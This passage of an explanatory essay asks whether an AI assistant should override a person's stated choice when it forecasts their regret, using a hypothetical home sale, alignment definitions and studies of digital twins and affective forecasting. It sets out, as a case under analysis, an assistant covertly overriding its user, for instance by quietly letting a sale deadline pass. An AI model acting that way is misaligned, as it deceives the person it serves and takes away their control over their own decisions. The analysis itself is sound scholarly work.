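# Deference to a Person's Stated View When an AI Assistant Understands Their Wishes Better

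## What does it mean to know a person's wishes better than the person states them?

An AI assistant carries out tasks at a person's request, such as drafting letters, writing code, comparing prices and, more and more, buying and booking things in the person's name. Nobody spells out a request completely, so the assistant has to guess what the person means, what they are after and what they would object to. If the guesses get good enough, the assistant may predict how a person will react to a decision more accurately than the person can. Researchers call the person on whose behalf an assistant acts the *principal*, a word from law and economics. They disagree about what an assistant owes a principal whose wishes it understands better than the principal states them.

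Developers already ask their systems both to understand people and to obey them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its public description of how its models should behave. In it, the company wrote that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". These two demands usually call for the same action, but they sometimes conflict.

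Suppose Ana, who is 58, tells her assistant on Monday to accept an offer for her house by Friday and to buy one on the coast. Using years of her messages and bank records, the assistant forecasts an 80% chance that within a year she will wish she had stayed. If the forecast is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 people given that figure will come to wish they had stayed, but the assistant cannot tell whether Ana will be one of them. The figure also doesn't measure how strong the wish will be or whether it will have passed by the third year.

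Ana's *stated view* is her order, together with anything else she says she wants, believes or expects to feel. A *predicted reaction* is the assistant's forecast of what she will say, choose or feel. The 80% is one kind of predicted reaction, a *predicted regret*. A *predicted interest* is the assistant's forecast of what would be good for her, whatever she will say about it. The assistant shows *deference* if it lets her stated view settle the matter and sells. It commits an *override* if it acts against her stated view because of a forecast, for instance by quietly letting Friday pass without selling. Should the assistant follow the order as Ana gave it, what she meant by it, or its own forecast of what she will approve of or benefit from?

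### Four versions of Ana's order

The answer depends a good deal on why the order and the forecast disagree. Here are four versions of the story.

- Ana has two offers, one from a family and one from a developer. She has told her sister she is selling to the family, and then she types the developer's name. This is a slip.
- Ana names the right offer, but she thinks the house on the coast does not flood. It does.
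- Ana has every fact about the house right. She expects to be happy there, and the assistant predicts that she will be lonely.
- Ana has heard and understood all of this. She accepts the risk of regret and wants to go anyway. A choice that a principal keeps after understanding the assistant's warning is a *settled choice*.

The slip is a problem of interpretation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. In the slip, Ana's instruction differs from her intention, and Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants an AI to follow instructions extremely literally. King Midas asked for everything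 he touched to turn to gold, and it did. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximize its score kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. An assistant that sells Ana's house to the developer because that is the name she typed makes the same kind of mistake.

An assistant can also interpret a request too freely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the argument rewritten. The document also warns against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. This matters for Ana because an assistant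 convinced that she will regret the move could pass off an override as interpretation, claiming that when she said "sell" she really meant "make me happy". One rough test is whether Ana, shown the assistant's reading, would say at once and without learning anything new, "yes, that's what I meant". She would say it about the family's offer but not about staying put.

The false belief about flooding fails that test. Ana said what she meant, but what she meant rests on an error. Gabriel's notion of informed preferences is meant for this case, since the assistant would do what she would want if she had the facts. The easiest way to find out what she would want is to show her the flood map and ask. If she can't be reached before Friday, or looks at the map and doesn't believe it, the assistant has to choose between following her order and following its own prediction of what she would want if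 informed. Gabriel points out that anyone who follows informed preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, and somebody has to decide what the filter corrects. Still, Ana wants a dry house by the sea, so an assistant that holds off buying one that floods is arguably serving her own purpose. Philosophers call this *soft paternalism*, which means interfering for the chooser's good only where the choice is uninformed or not voluntary.

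When the mistake concerns Ana's own feelings, the disputed fact is how she will feel in the future, and people ordinarily treat her as the authority on that. The assistant can offer statistics about others who moved at her age, or remind her of the summer she came home early from the islands. Ana can answer that she isn't those people and that it rained that summer. She may be wrong, but she could hear all the evidence and still reasonably disagree, which would be harder if the evidence were a flood map.

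In the settled choice, Ana and the assistant no longer disagree about the facts. She believes both "I will probably regret this" and "I want to do it," and the two are consistent. Perhaps she has wanted to live by the sea since she was nine and would rather try it and be sorry than never know. An assistant that overrides her cannot justify doing so by pointing to something she has missed. It has to hold that avoiding a likely regret matters more than her decision to risk it, and that the assistant should be the one to decide this. Hardly anyone objects to fixing the slip. The dispute grows from the flooded house to the mistaken forecast to the settled choice, as the assistant moves from correcting her mistakes to making the decision for her.

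The probability that Ana will regret the move could be 80% in any of the last three versions. From that number alone, an assistant can't tell whether she needs a flood map, a conversation or nothing. It also needs a model of why she would regret the move and how much of this she already knows.

### What she will say, how she will feel, what is good for her

The 80% is the predicted probability that she will wish she had stayed. We would need separate evidence to conclude that she will be unhappy, and further evidence to conclude that the move is bad for her.

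Predictions about what Ana will say or choose are the easiest to check, since the assistant can wait and see what she does. Developers also have the most data for this kind of prediction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how existing efforts to align AI systems rely on human preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. It objects that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, and that the click may not reflect their values. If Ana has spent every evening this month looking at houses on the coast, an assistant can be very confident that she will open the next listing, but it still has very little evidence about whether she would like living there in February.

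Behavior is an ambiguous guide even to what a person wants. Gabriel discusses a problem that the computer scientists Ng and Russell called degeneracy, which is that any observed behavior would be the best choice under many different *reward functions* (rules that score outcomes as better or worse). Say Ana has lived in the same house for thirty years. Her staying fits equally well with loving her street, hating packing, or never being able to afford to leave. An assistant could pick the wrong explanation and still predict correctly every year that she would stay, then be wrong when a good offer arrives. Gabriel adds that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people actually face, so it is hard to model situations that rarely come up, which for most people include selling a house.

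How Ana will feel is a different thing to predict, and nobody observes it directly. The usual method is to ask her, which only produces another statement. Suppose her daughter asks, a year after the move, how it's going. Ana misses her old street most evenings, but she dislikes admitting mistakes, so she calls the move the best thing she ever did. If that answer is the only record, training on it would reward an assistant that predicted what she said over one that correctly predicted how she felt. People can also sound less happy than they are, and plenty complain for decades about towns they would be miserable to leave.

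Knowing what is good for Ana may require more than predicting her feelings or desires. Some philosophers hold that well-being consists only in subjective experience or in getting what one desires, and on those views a good enough prediction of either would tell the assistant most of what it needs to know. Gabriel describes the most widespread accounts as broader, including physical health and security, shelter, education, social relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. On such an account, Ana could be content in a house an hour from the nearest hospital and from everyone she knows, and still be worse off. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how people who have had little opportunity and little hope become reconciled to deprivation more easily than others, so contentment can reflect what a person has learned to put up with. The move could also be good for Ana in the long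 run even if she is miserable during her first year by the sea.

Because autonomy is on that list, overriding Ana on the basis of her predicted interests is harder to justify. If running her own life is part of what is good for her, then taking the decision away harms her in one way by the assistant's own standard, and the assistant has to weigh that harm against loneliness or a flooded kitchen. More data about her reactions will not settle how much weight it should get. Gabriel makes the general point that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, since people could be mistaken.

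One response is to look at what produces a person's preferences. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, whereas values are supposed to be what the person really cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative and useful proxies for those things but the wrong final target. If Ana's order comes from a love of quiet, or from a wish to live nearer her brother, an assistant that recognizes this might usefully suggest renting on the coast for a winter before she sells anything. But values are hard to pin down, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* faults Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice. The further the assistant's goal is from what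 Ana says, the harder it is for anyone, including Ana, to check whether the assistant has met it.

Anyone who claims that an AI system "knows what people want" has to say what the system predicted and what the prediction was checked against. A system could match people's questionnaire answers nearly perfectly and still be unable to forecast loneliness.

### Trying to do what Ana wants

AI researchers call being on the principal's side *intent alignment*. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system A aligned with its human operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano used the more specific name, which distinguishes this idea from the many other things people mean by alignment.

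Christiano's definition of alignment requires only that an assistant try to do what H wants. His model is a human assistant who works as hard as possible to do so. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or fail to realize that H would mind one, and still count as aligned, because the definition concerns the assistant's motives and not its knowledge or ability. Christiano says that an assistant who knows everything about H will make fewer mistakes about what H wants, which makes it a better assistant but no more aligned.

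Christiano makes this precise by borrowing a distinction from philosophy between two readings of "trying to do what H wants". On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant aims to do whatever H wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, it aims at the particular thing H in fact wants. Suppose an assistant, A, goes to the store for apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants de dicto but not de re, because it isn't trying to get oranges. Christiano means the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned but mistaken. He thinks the de re reading is also defensible, but likes it less because it brings in extra problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

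The definition also covers when to ask questions. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask "apples or oranges?" by estimating how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It might just guess about fruit. When Ana types the developer's name on a contract for her house, it should ask, because the stakes are very high and she can answer in ten seconds.

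Ana's other three versions are harder for the definition to handle. The de dicto reading was made to excuse ignorance, but her assistant knows that she wants to go on Monday, that she might not want to if she saw the flood map, and that she will probably wish next spring that she had stayed. Even if it is trying to do "whatever Ana wants", it still needs to know which of these wants counts. Christiano wrote that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying the phrase is part of the alignment problem.

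An AI has *value alignment* when its own goals match what is valuable, for its principal or for people generally. The last of Gabriel's six targets is an example, since it has the agent do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, alignment researcher Seth Herd complains that people argue past each other because some mean value alignment while others mean personal intent alignment, his term for following a particular person's instructions or short-term wants. Herd considers value alignment better almost by definition, and probably harder to achieve. He thinks the main advantage of personal intent alignment is *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to keep its principal informed and able to correct, redirect or stop it. His version of intent alignment is narrower than Christiano's and gives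 a clearer answer about Ana, which is that the AI should read her order as she meant it and sell. Other researchers doubt the distinction between intent and value alignment. *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, for example, questions whether people have a single coherent intent to follow, and whether an AI that tried to follow it would stop short of following their values.

Whether a value-aligned assistant would keep Ana at home depends on which values it weighs most. It might stall the sale if it cared most about how her next few years go, but if it gave great weight to people running their own lives, it would sell the house and perhaps help her look for a dry one. Gabriel notes that a values-based approach can combine a person's direction with fixed limits, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Ana's move harms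 nobody else, so under Mill's principle she should be free to go.

The companies' own documents support both respecting a person's decisions and serving what matters to them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and describing it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". That could mean carrying out Ana's order, or acting instead on what the assistant thinks matters to her. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life, and to give appropriate weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Their example for autonomy is a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then attempt the fix the user's way. Unlike most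 bad bug fixes, Ana's sale can't be undone the next morning, and their document leaves Claude to judge how much that matters.

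## Do algorithms predict people's preferences better than people do?

Ana's assistant has grounds to doubt her order only if its forecast that she will regret the move is more reliable than her own expectation that she won't. Psychologists have compared formulas with human judges since the 1950s, and the formulas have often been more accurate. But a formula that predicts Ana's preferences better than her sister does may not predict them better than Ana herself does.

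### A formula that beats the person it copies

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to reproduce that clinician's judgments as closely as possible, without using the correct diagnoses. Most of these formulas predicted the diagnoses slightly more accurately than the clinicians they were modeled on.

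This is possible because people are inconsistent. A clinician may be tired, or still thinking about the previous patient, and so judge two identical sets of scores differently. The formula weighs the scores the same way every time. Suppose a clinician's judgments have a correlation of 0.40 with the true diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and a correlation of 0.80 with the output of the formula. If everything in the clinician's judgment that the formula leaves out is random noise, then

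clinician's accuracy = formula's accuracy × how closely the formula matches the clinician

so 0.40 = formula's accuracy × 0.80, and the formula's accuracy is 0.50. Under that assumption the formula wins whenever the clinician is less than perfectly consistent.

The assumption can fail, for example when a clinician departs from their usual rule because they notice that a patient misread the questions. The formula leaves out that information and may do worse than the clinician. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled studies covering 249 judgment tasks and found that models of judges did better than the judges on average, though not in every task.

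An assistant could build the same kind of model of Ana. If Ana scored forty house listings from 0 to 10, the assistant could work out how much weight she gives to quiet, light and distance from the sea. Suppose she gives a 4 to a house that those weights would put at 7. The 4 may be noise, and she might agree that 7 is closer to what she thinks. Or she might have noticed in the photographs that the kitchen faces a pub. Goldberg could tell noise from insight because he had the diagnoses, but nobody has an equivalent for Ana's houses until she has lived in one.

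### Beating friends and spouses

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) tested whether a computer could judge personality from Facebook Likes, the pages and topics a user has publicly approved of. They gave 86,220 volunteers a 100-item personality questionnaire and worked out which Likes went with which scores. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about the volunteer. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation between people that each accounts for, about 31% for the computer and 24% for the friends.

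*Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), a University of Cambridge press release, reports that the computer needed only 10 Likes to judge personality better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, too few to beat a spouse. According to the release, friends and relatives answered only ten questions about the person they were judging, so they could express what they knew only in fairly rough terms.

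In this comparison, the algorithm predicted the volunteers' answers more accurately than their acquaintances did. It could not have been more accurate than the volunteers themselves, because accuracy was measured against their own answers.

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that recommender systems, the kind of software that suggests films or products, predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did. The researchers chose jokes because people seemed likely to have the advantage there. In one experiment, described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in a column for Valley News (2016), they recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Each visitor rated 12 jokes, then saw four of their companion's ratings and guessed the other eight. The recommender system started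 from the same four ratings and also used ratings from 454 people to estimate how reactions to some jokes relate to reactions to others. It was clearly more accurate than the companions.

A husband has years of evidence about what makes his wife laugh, but he has probably never seen how 454 people rated the same 12 jokes. The system could use patterns in those ratings that no single companion had the data to notice. That advantage should carry over to other matters of taste that many people have rated. It is less clear how much it helps with a decision like Ana's, since few people rate how their lives went in the year after they sold a house. The museum study also didn't test the system against the person whose taste was being predicted, because that person's own ratings were used as the correct answers.

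### Digital twins and the arithmetic of consistency

Language models made it possible to predict answers to almost any question. In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person would, using a record of what that person has said. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about attitudes to topics such as politics, religion and family, and answered it again two weeks later. The first version of the paper became known for its finding that twins built from the interviews reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

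Researchers get the 85% figure by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's *test-retest consistency*, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. The figure is therefore not the share of answers the twins got right. The adjustment is meant to avoid penalizing a twin for missing an answer that the person wouldn't have repeated either.

A second study, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), put 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over several weeks. A language model then used each person's other answers to predict their responses to a set of classic psychology experiments and shopping questions. Its predictions were 71.72% accurate. When the participants answered the same questions again, their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.72%. Dividing the model's accuracy by the participants' consistency gives about 87.8%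 (the paper prints 87.67%).

Both percentages look more impressive than they are because Toubia and his coauthors gave partial credit for near misses. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person said 5 scores 83%. Random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of the participants' own consistency. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between random guessing and that consistency the twins closed, which was 12.55 of 22.55 points, or about 56%.

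The later version of the interview study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, allows a similar correction. It counts only exact matches as correct. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each survey question for everyone scored 59.3%, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Twins working from the interviews scored 69.4%, halfway from the first figure to the second. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised their score to 72.8%, two-thirds of the way. Park and colleagues got the best score, 75.2%, by fine-tuning a smaller model, which means training it further, on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict.

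So in both studies, asking the person and reusing what they said predicted their answer better than running the twin did.

A forecaster's accuracy can exceed a person's test-retest consistency, though. Suppose Ana would answer "yes" to a question nine times in ten and "no" otherwise, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. That is about 110% of her consistency, so the forecaster predicts her next answer better than her last answer does. Goldberg's formulas beat his clinicians for the same reason. Exceeding a person's consistency would be a real achievement for a twin, but neither study's twins did it.

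### Ana, or someone like Ana?

Most people would rather have a dry kitchen than a flooded one, so a twin can correctly predict this about Ana without knowing anything specific to her. Her assistant needs to know where she differs from other people, and there is weaker evidence that twins can predict those differences.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, brought back participants from *Twin-2K-500* for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. Twins that had a person's full record, including hundreds of answers about their personality, thinking and spending, scored 74.8%, again with partial credit. Twins that had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, scored 74.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. With no personal information, the model scored 73.4%, which was 1.4 points lower than with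 the full record.

Accuracy can hide this kind of failure, because a model that always gives a typical answer is never very far off. A stricter measure is the correlation across people on a single question, which shows whether the twins of people who answered high also answered high. This correlation averaged about 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for twins given only demographics, and 0.08 for twins given no personal data. Peng and his coauthors compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence. Personal data therefore helped, but the correlation is still too weak for the twins to be much use in predicting how one person differs from the next.

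The much higher correlations also reported in this literature often compare a twin's answers with one person's across many questions. This gives the twin credit for predicting preferences that most people share, such as liking puppies more than taxes. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several newer models on the *Twin-2K-500* tasks and found medium to large correlations across questions, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Overall accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, hardly better than the original result.

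Twins also tend to give more sensible answers than people do. One question in *Twin-2K-500* asks about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the participants refused it, but only 4% of their twins did, and in the models that Zhang and Ma tested, refusals ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. An assistant has to keep its prediction of how a person will react separate from its prediction of what is in their interest, and a twin that drifts toward the advisable answer mixes the two. An assistant that relied on such a twin might expect Ana to back out of buying the flooded house as soon as she saw the map, when the real Ana would still buy it.

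Predictions can be accurate on average even when they are wrong about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged, though the twins would no longer match their people. They found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer records didn't reliably fix this. That may not matter to a market researcher, but Ana's assistant serves only her, and the average won't help it if she is unusual.

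The interview study is the best counterevidence. Twins built from demographics alone agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and the actual person 73% of the time, so they had captured something about the individual. These results probably differ from Peng's partly because the questions were closer to the information the twins were given. Park and his coauthors removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. Peng's participants faced new material, and a personality questionnaire may not be much help in predicting whether someone will share a particular article.

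Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got some of the strongest results, again using a record that closely matched the questions. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey that covers work, family, spending and use of time, then predicted held-out answers from the same survey. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the figure in Peng's study. By contrast, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave somewhat older models a person's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently help, and for people with unusually high or low scores, the models often produced scores near the middle. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell had predicted personality well from Facebook data,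 but they had fitted their model to the Likes and questionnaire scores of thousands of people.

Choices are harder to predict than opinions. The interview study included games in which participants divided real money with others or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible error, the most detailed twins were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using participants' own earlier choices gave 0.21. The two-hour interviews about participants' lives had not helped predict how they would play. Park and his coauthors suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves, but not how that affects their behavior when something is at stake.

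*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) contains the test closest to what a shopping assistant does. It tests how well language models predict whether people would buy particular products at particular prices, such as a 30-pack of fruit juice for $9.43. A coin flip would be right half the time. A small model that read each person's full survey history was right 57% of the time on one occasion and 56% on another. When it instead read a short profile of how careful the person was with money and how much they liked unusual brands, its accuracy rose to about 62%. Larger models that read the full history did no better than that. The participants gave the same answer on both occasions 85% of the time.

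### Who holds the answer key?

All of these studies compare the system's prediction with something the person said or chose. This is a reasonable test of whether a system can predict what a person will say, but it can't show that the system knows better than they do. If the person's own statement is the standard, they are right by definition, and the system can at best match them.

Checking predictions against her *next* statement doesn't fix this. Suppose Ana says on Monday that she would rate life on the coast 9 out of 10. Her assistant predicts that by Thursday, after a long talk with her sister, she will say 6, and she does. The assistant has shown that it can predict her changes of mind, but 6 may be no nearer than 9 to how she would find life on the coast, since her sister may just have been persuasive.

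Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) call the general difficulty an "inversion problem". The real goal depends on a mental state that behavioral data do not measure directly, so someone has to infer it from behavior. In one of their examples, a smart pantry could predict perfectly that its owner will finish a bag of chips every night, and the owner could still wish each morning that the chips hadn't been there.

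*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from records of what they do on their computers, including motives they may not have noticed in themselves. One example is a user, Amy, who prefers a certain writing program "because it reinforces her identity as a 'serious' academic". The researchers collected 174 ratings of the system's output and an existing system's. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new system's insights scored higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). If Amy said the line about her was wrong, she might be right, or she might not have noticed the motive, and her rating wouldn't show which. Her agreement would be weak evidence too, since people also accept flattering or clever-sounding descriptions that aren't true.

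To show that a forecast is better than a person's statement, researchers need a criterion outside the statement, such as whether Ana still lives on the coast in three years or how satisfied she is after living there. In the Facebook study, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used criteria such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality scores predicted some of these better than the volunteers' self-ratings did.

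Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a machine beating the person, but the comparison was narrow. It used the volunteers' ratings of their own personalities, not forecasts of their own health or drug use. A man's conscientiousness score is an indirect way to find out whether he smokes, even if he filled in the questionnaire himself. A computer can predict this better from his Likes, but he could answer more accurately still if someone asked him whether he smokes.

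### A fair contest between Ana and her assistant

The decisive experiment would have both the person and the model forecast how the person will later rate something. For example, before Ana moves, she forecasts how satisfied she will be after a year, from 0 to 10, and the assistant makes its own forecast without seeing hers. A year later, researchers ask her for the rating without reminding her of either number. If she forecast 9, the assistant forecast 6, and she now says 7, she was off by two points and the assistant by one. Because one case isn't enough evidence, the researchers would repeat this with many people and compare the average errors.

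People usually experience only the options they choose, and they tend to choose ones they have overrated. Judging their forecasts by those options alone would therefore make them look like worse forecasters than they are. If Ana looks at ten houses and buys her favorite, for example, she was probably too optimistic about it. Researchers can't realistically assign houses at random, but they could have people forecast how much they would like various films, restaurant meals or weekend trips, and then assign those at random.

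The model should also have to beat simple baselines, such as the average rating across all people, or Ana's own forecast with a standard correction. If people who move typically overestimate their satisfaction by 1.5 points, subtracting 1.5 from Ana's 9 gives 7.5, which is closer to her eventual 7 than the assistant's 6 was. Psychologists have documented systematic errors in how people forecast their feelings, so a model could beat people's raw forecasts just by correcting for optimism, without understanding anything about Ana in particular.

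Finally, the researchers should check whether the two forecasts contain different information. They could fit an equation of the form

later rating = a + b × Ana's forecast + c × assistant's forecast

to the whole sample. If *b* came out near zero, people's own forecasts would add nothing once the assistant had spoken. If *b* and *c* were both clearly positive, the best forecast would combine them. An assistant could win on average error and still be leaving out something that only Ana knows.

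Ana might still overstate her satisfaction, as she might to her daughter, but unlike her order on Monday, her rating would come after the experience. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking her several times, on ordinary days and without mentioning the move, and by looking at what she does, such as whether she has started reading listings in her old town.

### How much better could a forecast get?

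So far, algorithms have clearly beaten other people at judging our personalities and predicting our taste in jokes. An assistant that books a comedy show for Ana has more reason to trust its own forecast than her sister's. For opinions and purchases that Ana can state herself, digital twins are still a worse guide than her last answer. None of these digital twin studies tested forecasts of how a person will feel a year after a decision like hers.

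Algorithmic predictions could still become much more accurate. On survey questions with ordered answers, the predictions of the twins in the interview study had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, while people's own answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76. If the difference between a person's two answers is random noise, a perfect forecast of the stable part of their opinion would have a correlation of about 0.87 with their answers (the square root of 0.76). A better system could therefore predict a person's answers more accurately than their own previous answers do, but to exceed 0.87 it would also have to predict their moods.

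More of the same data may not raise accuracy much. When Park and his coauthors deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann also found diminishing returns as they added survey answers. Training on other people's answers to the same questions helped more, raising the smaller model's accuracy in the interview study from 69.0% to 75.2%. For Ana, the equivalent would be records of many people who moved at her age, including what they were like beforehand and how they felt later. A company whose assistant serves millions of people could collect such records, and a system trained on them could learn things about moving house that no individual learns from doing it two or three times.

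Even a superhuman system's predictions would be limited by facts that don't exist yet. Whether Ana is lonely may depend on who buys the house next door in October. If so, an 80% forecast of regret might be the best anyone could make on Monday, and a more intelligent assistant would give the same number with better reasons.

The person's own advantage is private knowledge, and the assistant can get some of that by asking. Once Ana has said why she expects to be happy, the assistant can use her reasons in its forecast. If it has learned how much weight such statements deserve, it should, on average, do at least as well as her statement alone, because it can always repeat what she said. So we should expect a good enough assistant to predict better than Ana eventually, but that might be partly because she told it what she thought. Its forecasts could get worse if it stopped listening to her.

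## How wrong are people about what they will feel and want later?

In the third version of Ana's story, she has every fact about the house right and may be wrong only about how she will feel there. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*. In dozens of studies, they have asked people how they expect to feel after some event and compared the answers with how people actually felt. The forecasts are often wrong, and they tend to err in the same directions. But an assistant would have reason to set Ana's forecast aside only if her error were also the kind that makes her choose the wrong house.

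### Bad news wears off sooner than people expect

American universities usually employ assistant professors for some years before deciding whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. For *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in general at various times after getting tenure or being denied it. They also asked former assistant professors whose cases the university had decided in the previous ten years how happy they were now.

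| Outcome | Average forecast | Average reported |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Given tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Turned down, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Given tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to matter much more in the first five years than it seems to have. Their forecasts for the later years were about right.

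The 4.71 is uncertain because only seven people in the study had been denied tenure in the past five years. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people, and those who would be most upset by a denial may have worked hardest to avoid one. Gilbert and his coauthors therefore followed 25 voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. The 15 whose candidate lost had expected their happiness to average 4.07 a month later. It averaged 5.33, about the same as before the vote, and they thought better of the winner, George W. Bush, than they had expected to.

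The paper's explanation is that people are good at talking themselves out of misery but don't expect to do so. To test this, the researchers had women students apply for a $25 job trying out products, then rejected them all. Some believed that one business student had decided alone, using questions that had little to do with the job. Others believed that three students had judged them independently on relevant questions and had all rejected them. The first kind of rejection is much easier to explain away. Beforehand, both groups expected to be about two points less happy, on a ten-point scale, ten minutes after a rejection. Ten minutes after the actual rejection, the women with three judges were 1.26 points below their starting mood, and the women with one judge were back where they had started.

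People also forget how much else will be going on. Football fans who imagine a big win think about the game and leave out next week's deadlines at work (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). Psychologists call this *focalism*. The best-known case is close to Ana's. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, though both groups expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California, presumably because they were thinking about the weather. Ana may similarly be thinking about the sea and overlooking practical tasks such as finding a new dentist.

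But Ana's supposed mistake is expecting to be too happy, and the 1998 studies give less support for that kind of error. In the first three, which covered breakups, tenure and the election, the tendency to overestimate bad feelings was fairly strong (a correlation of about 0.4), while the tendency to overestimate good ones was much weaker (0.02 to 0.12). If anything, these results suggest that Ana would cope with a disappointing move better than she or a naive assistant would guess.

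### The poster that can't go back

*Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) describes a mistake that leads people to prefer the less satisfying option. Harvard students ranked nine art posters and then chose to take home either their third or their fourth favorite. The experimenter told some students that they could swap it at any time in the next month, and told the others that the choice was final. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice had moved their poster up the ranking by 0.71 places on average, while students who could still swap had hardly moved theirs. Other students, asked to predict their later rankings, didn't expect the option to swap to make a difference.

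Gilbert and Ebert then described both versions of the study to 89 more students and asked which they would rather join. About 66% picked the one that allowed swaps, which would probably have left them less fond of their poster. The finding about fondness rests on rankings from only 29 students, and posters are cheap. Gilbert and Ebert also accept that being able to reconsider is valuable when people know little about what they are choosing, such as a place to live. If Ana rented on the coast for a winter, she would find out whether she was lonely there, but she might also keep comparing it with home. She would have more reason to make the best of it if she had sold her home.

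### Choosing February's house in August

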